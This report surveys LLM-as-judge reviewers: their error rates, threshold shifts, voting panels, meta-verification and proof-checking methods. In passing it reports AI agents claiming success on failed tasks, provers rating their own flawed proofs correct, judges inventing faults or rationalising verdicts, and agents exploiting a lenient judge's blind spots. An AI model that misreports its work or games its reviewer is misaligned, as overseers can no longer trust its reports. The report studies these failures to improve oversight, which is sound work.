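Missing a planted error doesn't prove that a reviewer's justification was empty. A reviewer might honestly report testing the payment code with late replies and still miss a planted bug that appears only when the server restarts. The organisation should add a restart test to the evidence it requires rather than fine that reviewer for an empty justification.

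## Automated reviewers: approving too much, then rejecting too much

Researchers call a language model that does the reviewer's job a *judge*. Its prompt contains the original request, the output and some instructions, and it writes a verdict, with or without reasons. Organisations use judges to check chatbot answers, code changes and the work of AI agents, which produce far more than people could read.

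Anthropic, for example, offers a reviewer that re-reads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the log of what ran. It looks for claims that don't match the record, such as a result reported as computed when nothing ran. Each finding shows the claim and the evidence against it, and Claude corrects the work or explains why the finding doesn't apply. The reviewer does not re-run analyses or judge whether the method suited the question. As described, this rule is one-sided because the reviewer gives evidence only for its objections.

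Automated reviewers are much easier to test than people, because researchers can run them on thousands of outputs whose faults they already know. The results show large mistakes in both directions, with reviewers approving faulty outputs and rejecting sound ones.

### Models that accept unfinished work

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, computers and phones. Three people independently decided whether each agent had completed its task, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the recordings. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions at every step, and could approve the work by calling it a success.

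| Judge | Accuracy | Failed tasks cleared | Successful tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 12.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 12.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 have almost the same accuracy, but Sonnet approved far more failed tasks, and GPT-5 flagged five times as many successful ones as Sonnet did. An organisation that compared only their accuracy would think they were interchangeable.

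Most of the 27 judges were lenient. Together, they wrongly approved three recordings for every one they wrongly rejected, and the ratio was about two to one among the strongest judges. This is partly because the recordings contained more failures than successes, so equal rates of both mistakes would have produced a ratio of 1.3 to one. Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two-thirds of all mistakes and was the most common mistake for every judge. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the few stricter models, which caught more failures but also rejected more successes.

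Judges seem to approve failed work mainly because of the agents' own accounts. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but removing the agents' written reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. The text therefore helps judges, but it also misleads them when an agent declares success after failing. On 284 especially difficult recordings, many of which ended this way, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, about as often as a judge that failed every agent would have been.

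Most of a lenient judge's flags can still be false if faults are rare. If 2% of outputs are faulty, a judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates would clear about four of the 20 faulty outputs in every 1,000 and flag the other 16, along with about 25 sound ones.

### Feedback on students' programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found stronger leniency in older models. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then the same models judged all the feedback. The models were versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3 and 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Qwen and DeepSeek. People checked the feedback from six of them and found about 7.5% of it invalid because it gave wrong advice or described code that wasn't there.

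Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strict exception, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model.

These judges already had to give reasons for either verdict. Their prompt required them to identify the student's mistakes, compare the program with a corrected version, and write a short analysis of each comment before calling it valid or invalid. This resembles a two-sided rule, yet most of the judges still approved at least three-quarters of the faults. The analyses may have helped somewhat, but the study did not test a prompt without them.

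The code's appearance may partly explain the leniency. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that LLM judges give code too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and give too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. In one case, the judge gave the code four out of five, while a person gave it two.

The examples in a prompt can also make a judge lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given worked examples that mostly ended in acceptance had an acceptance rate 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. When the examples were skewed equally far towards rejection, the judge's acceptance rate stayed close to people's.

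### A different threshold or better discrimination

A judge that catches more faults may have become better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, or it may just need less evidence before it objects. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault, usually more if the output is faulty, and that the reviewer objects when the evidence passes a threshold. *Discrimination* is how far apart the faulty and sound outputs appear to the reviewer. The formula in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures it as

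*z*(share of faulty outputs flagged) − *z*(share of sound outputs flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is about 0.84 and *z*(5%) is about −1.64. The careful reviewer from the first section, who catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, therefore has a discrimination of about 2.5. Moving the threshold changes both shares but not the discrimination.

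| | Lenient threshold | Careful reviewer | Strict threshold | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 50% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Sound outputs flagged | 0.6% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Discrimination | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Faults cleared, per 1,000 outputs with 50 faulty | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sound outputs flagged, per 1,000 | 6 | 47.5 | 190 | 47.5 |
| Correct verdicts | 96.9% | 94.25% | 80.75% | 95% |

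The strict threshold catches as many faults as better discrimination does, but produces four times as many false flags. It is preferable to the careful reviewer only if a false clearance does more than 19 times as much harm as a false flag. The lenient reviewer has the highest accuracy even though it misses half the faults.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift in five judges. Each judge accepted or rejected an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which were supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the customer reviews shown to the judge always revealed which. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of how it had reached its choice. Every judge saw each recommendation both without an account and with accounts of increasing detail, up to a list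 of steps in which the assistant claimed to have checked everything.

| | No account | Most detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations caught | 99% | 100% |
| Sound recommendations flagged | 39% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Discrimination | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The detailed account made the judges flag more recommendations but did not noticeably change how well they told the recommendations apart. The effect was largest in Qwen3-Next 80B, whose false flags rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed little. These figures come from a version in which the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Adding the names greatly reduced false flags, but false flags still rose in the three susceptible models as the account became more detailed.

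Many of the remaining objections were based only on the lack of a customer review confirming a particular requirement. In effect, the judges that raised them treated the recommendation as faulty until proven sound, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so.

The agents' accounts in *OSReward* appeared to have the opposite effect, making judges too lenient. One possible reason is that the restaurant judges always had the decisive evidence in front of them, while judges of computer tasks had to work out from a few screenshots whether the agent had finished. Chen and colleagues say their result does not cover hidden errors.

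### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested the effect of requiring a judge to explain its verdict. For each of more than 700 programming tasks, they gave five models a correct program and a faulty one, along with a description of what the program should do. The models could not run the code.

One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for a short explanation. The full prompt asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive result, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejects, which this report calls a false flag. Their "false positive" is an incorrect program that the model accepts, which this report calls a false clearance.

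The table gives their results for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems.

| Judge | False flags: yes or no only | False flags: with explanation | False flags: full prompt | False clearances: yes or no only | False clearances: full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
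| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

With the full prompt, every model rejected more correct programs and approved fewer faulty ones than with the yes-or-no prompt. GPT-4o caught four more faulty programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, a larger set of simple problems, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

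Most of this change was a shift in threshold. By the formula above, discrimination on HumanEval stayed at about 2.0 for Gemini and fell from 1.9 to 1.7 for Mistral and from 0.8 to 0.5 for Llama. It rose from 2.6 to 2.9 for Claude, but that rise depends on catching only three more faults. GPT-4o missed no faults under the full prompt, so the formula gives no finite value. A standard correction for such cases puts its discrimination at about 2.1, down from 2.6.

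The full prompt is a one-sided rule that requires reasons only for objections. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to correct any figure they rejected objected less often. The models objected more often, although they had to write an explanation and a new program each time. The prompt may have led them to expect a fault, since two of its three steps applied only to faulty programs.

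The order of the steps also matters, because a model writes its answer from beginning to end and an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot inform it, though some models reason privately first. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that when judges had to give a score first, they made up reasons to support it. Jin and Chen found signs of the same problem in 61 cases where GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of these, GPT-4o rejected a program that its explanation described as correct.

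The explanations for false flags also looked substantial enough that a reader would have to check the code to discover that the fault didn't exist. Of 4,190 such explanations, 48% described a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% described a supposed mistake in handling boundary cases, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Few were about style or speed.

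These models are no longer current, but prompt wording also affects newer ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, judge 600 answers to difficult exam questions. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, though they also saw the official answers, which made the task much easier. False clearances made up 81% of their mistakes with a brief prompt and 52% with a long one that set out detailed instructions, examples and a reasoning procedure, while accuracy hardly changed. The researchers based most of the correct labels on agreement among the judges, so the test would miss mistakes that nearly all of them shared.

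### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen's remedy uses the judge's proposed fix as evidence. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, software runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description.

| Result of the tests | What happens to the objection |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass and behave the same way | Overturned, because the fix was unnecessary |
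| The original passes and the fix fails | Overturned, because the fix made the program worse |
| The original fails and the fix passes | Upheld |
| Both fail | The software relies on the benchmark's tests alone and lets the judge try again up to twice; if the matter remains unresolved, the objection stands |

Under the full prompt, the five models' average false-flag rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs, a smaller set of classic algorithms with known bugs. False-clearance rates rose slightly in most cases. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's rose from 0% to 1.8% because some faulty programs passed the tests.

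This procedure places a burden of production on a judge that flags a fault, and the judge often can't meet it when the fault is invented. A judge can easily write that a loop stops too early, but if the proposed fix doesn't change the program's behaviour, the claim has no support. The results probably overstate how well the procedure would work elsewhere. The benchmarks came with tests that their correct programs were known to pass, and anyone with equally good tests could run them on the original program without asking a judge. The method is most useful when the available tests are incomplete and the proposed fix suggests where to look. It is harder to apply to something like a disputed medical recommendation, where there may be nothing to run.

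### Panels and vetoes

Another possible remedy is to use several judges. An organisation can clear an output if most of them approve it, or let a minority block it. Jain and colleagues found that majority voting among their 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Under a *minority veto*, where four objections were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% and still recognised 95.5% of the valid feedback.

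The veto lowers the panel's threshold for objecting, which makes sense when its members are too lenient, but a panel of strict judges would need the opposite rule. Jain and colleagues used human-labelled feedback to choose the number four, but the panel still approved more than two-thirds of the faults. About 26% of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

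Suppose three judges each catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs, and that a single objection blocks an output. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses 0.8% of faults but blocks 14.3% of sound outputs. If they all make the same mistakes, it misses 20% of faults and blocks 5% of sound outputs, the same as one judge.

Real panels have a good deal in common with the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

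number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their mistakes)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

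Strong models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the mistakes of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two answers was better, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made the panel's votes more independent, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still the most accurate.

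Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that five votes from a small Qwen model were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one vote.

### Correcting the totals

An organisation can also measure a judge's mistakes on outputs that people have labelled, and adjust its totals accordingly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for the true share of sound outputs:

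(share of outputs cleared + share of faults caught − 1) ÷ (share of sound outputs cleared + share of faults caught − 1)

Suppose a judge clears 96% of sound outputs and catches 25% of faults, roughly as in Jain and colleagues' study, and clears 94.4% of all outputs. The formula estimates the share of outputs that are sound as (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), or about 92.4%. Because the divisor is only 0.21, an error of one percentage point in the share cleared changes this estimate by almost five points. A poor judge therefore needs much more labelled data than a good one. Even for a judge that clears 90% of sound outputs and catches 70% of faults, Lee and colleagues calculate that narrowing the uncertainty range to ten percentage points can take about 200 labelled cases.

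Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version that jointly estimated the quality of each model's feedback and the reliability of each judge. With labelled feedback from five models, their estimate of the share of valid feedback from a sixth was off by at most 1.2 percentage points on average across the tests, compared with 2.8 for the minority veto. Such an estimate is useful for deciding which model to buy, but it doesn't identify which outputs a review queue should stop.

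### Judges that can inspect the work

A judge with tools can gather its own evidence by running code, opening files or querying a database. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the judge from a misleading hint. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B to judge the work of AI agents on five sets of tasks, all with known results.

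Each judge first reviewed every piece of work three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the review with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. This false cue overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one example, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still failed the agent.

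The Claude models usually found the right evidence. In about 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated much as before, reached the correct conclusion in its written reasoning, then changed its verdict to agree with the supposed expert. The other two models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success did.

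Brown and colleagues also tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some cues had pointed towards the truth and corrected wrong verdicts, so the researchers measured both effects.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to trust earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past reviews | 8% | 13% |
| Specific evidence required for every criterion before passing the work | 16% | 19% |
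| A second check that overturns failures without a specific observed fault | 16% | 29% |

The last two rows are close to the two halves of a two-sided rule, and each barely reduced the harm. Requiring evidence before passing the work does not help a judge resist a false report of failure. A judge that gathers the right evidence and then ignores it needs a different remedy from one that never looked for it. The warning worked much better, but the researchers knew what kind of cue it had to counter, and it also removed most of the helpful corrections.

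### Incentives without effort

The effort thresholds in the inspection model do not predict what a language model will do. In the inspection model, a human reviewer avoids looking because it takes effort (*c*), and avoids objecting because that takes more (*f*). A language model does not get tired. Jin and Chen's models did not object less when asked to write more, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that setting their judges to reason less changed neither their accuracy nor the balance of their mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that more reasoning helped weak judges by a few points and the best ones hardly at all.

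The incentives that lead a hurried official to click "accept" also apply to an organisation that pays for an automated reviewer. Judging all 1,019 recordings cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. The best judge that cost less than $3 was right on only 57% of the difficult recordings, compared with about 70% for Opus. An organisation that bears little of the harm from a missed fault has reason to choose the cheap judge anyway.

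Fines and bonuses for individual reviews also serve no purpose when the reviewer is a model, because it earns no wage. Audits and planted errors are still useful for measuring how many faults the model catches and how many correct outputs it flags. The organisation can then use the results to adjust the model, the prompt or the voting rule.

Empty justifications are a bigger problem with automated reviewers, because a model can easily produce a detailed and plausible justification for either verdict. A log from separate software that ran the test is much better evidence, provided the reviewer cannot edit it.

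The error rate may not stay fixed either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* points out that a lenient judge makes consistent mistakes, so an automated process that keeps revising an agent to get the judge's approval can exploit them. The agent may then produce more of the faults the judge overlooks.

Incentives matter most while a developer is training the judge. If training rewards only correct verdicts and faults are rare, a judge can earn almost the full reward by approving everything, as a human reviewer can on gold questions. Showing it equal numbers of faulty and sound outputs would remove that advantage, but the judge could still earn the full reward for flagging a faulty output even if the fault it named didn't exist. Some developers therefore also reward judges for reporting real faults.

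## Training automated reviewers to report only faults that exist

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek rewards its judges for reporting real faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a judge to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which a formal proof checker cannot read.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The judge then read each proof, described any faults and gave its own score. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ is the judge's, the first version of the reward was

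reward = format × score match

score match = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

"Format" is 1 if the judge's answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. This reward does not depend on what the judge wrote about the proof. If the real flaw was in step 7, the judge could report a nonexistent one in step 3, give a score of 0 and still receive the full reward.

To fix this, mathematicians also rated the judge's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those ratings. This second check, called *meta-verification*, asks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. The rating is 0 if every reported fault is invalid and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis whose faults are all valid gets 1, unless its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults. The judge's new reward was

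reward = format × score match × meta-verifier's rating

The table shows the effect, assuming that the format is correct and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Proof | Judge's report | First reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaw | Score 0, with the real flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal flaw | Score 0, with one real flaw and one invented | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatal flaw | Score 0, with only invented flaws | 1 | 0 |
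| Fatal flaw | Score 1, no faults found | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Score 1, no faults found | 1 | 1 |

Because the parts are multiplied together, a judge can't make up for invented faults with an accurate score.

After this training, the average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, and the judge scored the proofs as accurately as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the judge had been trained to get high ratings from that same model, so some of the improvement may reflect the meta-verifier's biases rather than better reasoning. Ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

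The researchers used the same idea to train the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded it for both tasks:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score match × meta-verifier's rating)

A model that submits a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect receives a reward of 0. If it describes the flaw accurately and scores the proof 0, it receives 0.24. A rigorous proof that the model recognises as rigorous receives 1, so the model does best by finding and repairing its mistakes before it answers.

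### Finding more faults and inventing more

Earlier work on critic models had shown that finding faults and inventing them are closely linked. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of it. The critic caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors who reviewed the code themselves, but it also reported more imaginary or trivial faults.

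The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the planted bug, and the more likely it was to include a false or petty complaint. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + length setting × number of passages criticised

A higher length setting favoured longer critiques, which contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors working with the critic achieved a better trade-off. They started from its comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, in effect doing the meta-verification, and sometimes added their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as the critic's but contained fewer invented or trivial faults.

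A model can do this second job too, because checking one named fault is easier than searching a whole proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on research-level proofs, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Discrimination, measured in a standard way as the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged single reported faults.

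Their system, OSVerify, therefore reviews each solution in two steps. It first divides the solution into parts and lists everything that might be wrong with each. It then examines each suspected fault separately and classifies it as nonexistent, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The researchers compared this with repeated votes on the whole solution, and allowed each method to wrongly flag no more than 5% of sound solutions.

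| Wrong solutions caught | Repeated votes | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues chose each method's cut-off using the same solutions they tested it on, so results on new solutions would probably be somewhat worse. The comparison still suggests that a judge can be allowed to identify many possible faults, provided that something filters them before they become flags.

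### Labelling new proofs without experts

As DeepSeek's proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and mathematicians needed longer to score the proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring.

1. The judge analyses the proof *n* times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the system runs *m* meta-verifications and accepts the analysis if a majority confirm its findings.
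3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them were accepted, the proof receives that score.
4. If no attempt produced a confirmed fault, the proof receives a score of 1.
5. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

The paper doesn't give values for *n*, *m* or *k*. Suppose *k* = 2 and a proof gets eight analyses, with five meta-verifications of each reported problem. Three analyses report a fatal flaw and five report nothing. The proof scores 0 if the meta-verifications confirm two of the three reports, and 1 if they confirm none. If they confirm only one, the evidence is too weak for either label, and the proof goes to a mathematician or is thrown away.

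In legal terms, an objection carries a burden of production, and the majority vote and *k* set the standard of proof. Clearance requires only that every objection fail. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

Without meta-verification, repeated review attempts would reject nearly every proof, including sound ones. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of inventing a fault in a sound proof. The chance of at least one invented fault is then 34% after eight attempts and 96% after 64. If meta-verification rejects 90% of invented faults, those chances fall to about 4% and 27%. Requiring more than one confirmed analysis would lower them further.

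### Repeated attempts that miss the same faults

Repeated attempts, like panels of judges, help less when they share the same mistakes. In the worked example, one inspection misses 20% of faults, so two attempts would both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes were independent.

Suppose instead that the judge can never detect a particular tenth of the faults, perhaps because it shares a misconception with the model that wrote the proof. It finds each of the others eight times out of nine, so its average catch rate is still 80%.

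| Attempts | Faults missed, if attempts are independent | Faults missed, if one in ten is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 10% |

If 20 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty, both judges release four faulty outputs after one attempt. After eight attempts, the first judge releases almost none, while the second still releases two, and more attempts don't reduce that number.

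*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the general theory. Faults that survive early checks are disproportionately the ones the judge is worst at detecting, so each further check achieves less than the one before. In one example, half of the answers are wrong, a single check misses 30% of wrong answers, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the answers that pass are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent.

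Real judges behave much more like the second column than the first. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for university-level proofs and accepted a proof only if the judge cleared it in all eight attempts.

| | One attempt | Eight attempts, if independent | Eight attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty proofs flagged | 77.0% | Over 99.99% | 85.0% |
| Sound proofs cleared | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

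Because the eight attempts mostly agreed, the rule missed 15% of the faulty proofs, but it also accepted most of the sound ones.

Han recommends changing the kind of check rather than adding more of the same, for instance by using a model from another family or a tool that gathers different evidence. *VStress* also reports that repeated calls to one checker add less than calls to distinct ones. But even different leading models can miss the same mistake. Nie and colleagues describe a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake in the draft that human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

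### Flags that name the wrong fault

Kong and colleagues also tested how often general-purpose models find the real fault in a proof. They collected 888 proofs written by models and had experts mark every error, separating fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Each model judged the proofs and explained its verdicts. A meta-verifier then compared the explanations with the experts' notes. This meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. Its task is much easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier because it has the experts' notes.

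| Judge | Sound proofs cleared | Faulty proofs flagged | Faulty proofs flagged for adequate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly flagged a proof as faulty, its explanation was wrong or seriously incomplete about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged far fewer faulty proofs but usually gave a good reason when it did. Both were leading models in mid-2026, and newer versions may do better.

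A judge that flags a faulty proof for the wrong reason still stops it, so an organisation that looks only at verdicts would count this as a success. But the author would then try to repair a step that was correct. Meta-verification could also cause some of these faulty proofs to be cleared, since it would dismiss the invented fault and might leave no other reason to reject the proof. A system that adds a second check therefore needs a judge that finds the real faults, or it may release more faulty outputs than before.

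Of the 95 sound proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected in the error analysis, it rejected 94 because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. These flags pointed to real features of the proofs, so checking only whether a reported fault exists would not have prevented them. The second check must also cover whether the fault matters, which depends on what the reviewer is deciding. When Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, it found mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, but the main conclusions held once they were corrected. A referee would want to know about every mistake, though someone deciding whether to rely on the theorems could have accepted all 11 preprints.

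Kong and colleagues trained one version of their judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and explanations, to see whether rewarding good explanations also improves verdicts. The version trained on both flagged 72.1% of faulty proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and cleared about as many sound ones. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to fewer than five proofs and could be due to chance.

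### Evidence for "no fault found"

Meta-verification is one-sided because it checks only the faults that an analysis reports. DeepSeek instructs the meta-verifier to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even when the proof contains obvious errors. During training, a judge that wrongly clears a proof is still penalized, because its score is compared with the mathematicians' score. A new proof has no such score, so there is nothing to check the judge's clearance against.

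*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a prompt for judging mathematical solutions that tells the judge to name a specific error that changes the answer, and to clear the solution if a suspicion is ambiguous. This protects sound solutions from invented faults but also clears every doubtful one.

Many failed attempts to find a fault can still be good evidence that a proof is correct. For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeek's system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 analyses or it ran out of rounds. Mathematicians who assessed the best proofs found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and on the others it usually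 identified the real faults in its own work. These results support trusting the method on competition problems, but research papers are longer and their faults may be harder to see.

Several projects from 2026 require more than a failed search. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The gap was easy to see with the earlier conclusion written beside the later argument.

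A clearance in this format covers specific steps, so an auditor can recheck any of them. It can still be wrong, especially if the rewriting changes the argument. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, the method found more errors than an ordinary judge did but still missed roughly 40% after eight runs.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* tests a stricter rule. In the system that Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) studied, a model breaks an answer into steps and supports each one with a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. Other models check the steps. The system certifies the answer if every step passes and otherwise declines to answer.

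On difficult science questions, 56.3% of the model's first answers were right, compared with 87.6% of the certified answers. But the system certified an answer in only 35% of attempts. Asking the same model each question repeatedly and keeping only answers with enough agreement gave 82.9% accuracy at the same coverage, with a similar amount of generated text. The difference in accuracy between certification and this method could easily be due to chance.

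The justifications were less reliable than the answers. Outside AI auditors, who did not know the correct answers, accepted only 61% to 68% of the certified arguments, depending on how the researchers combined their verdicts. Some of those rejections may be the auditors' mistakes, since no mathematician or formal checker settled the disagreements. Refusals to certify were also hard to interpret. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the system failed to write the argument in the required form. Treating those refusals as flags would be a mistake, since nobody had checked the arguments for faults.

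*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies a similar idea to the work of AI agents. The judge returns a certificate that lists the agent's claims, the checks they require and the evidence for each. The judge derives the acceptance criteria from the task before it sees the agent's work, so the agent cannot replace the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given. The certificate also separates facts that the judge must confirm in the finished work from those it can confirm from the agent's log.

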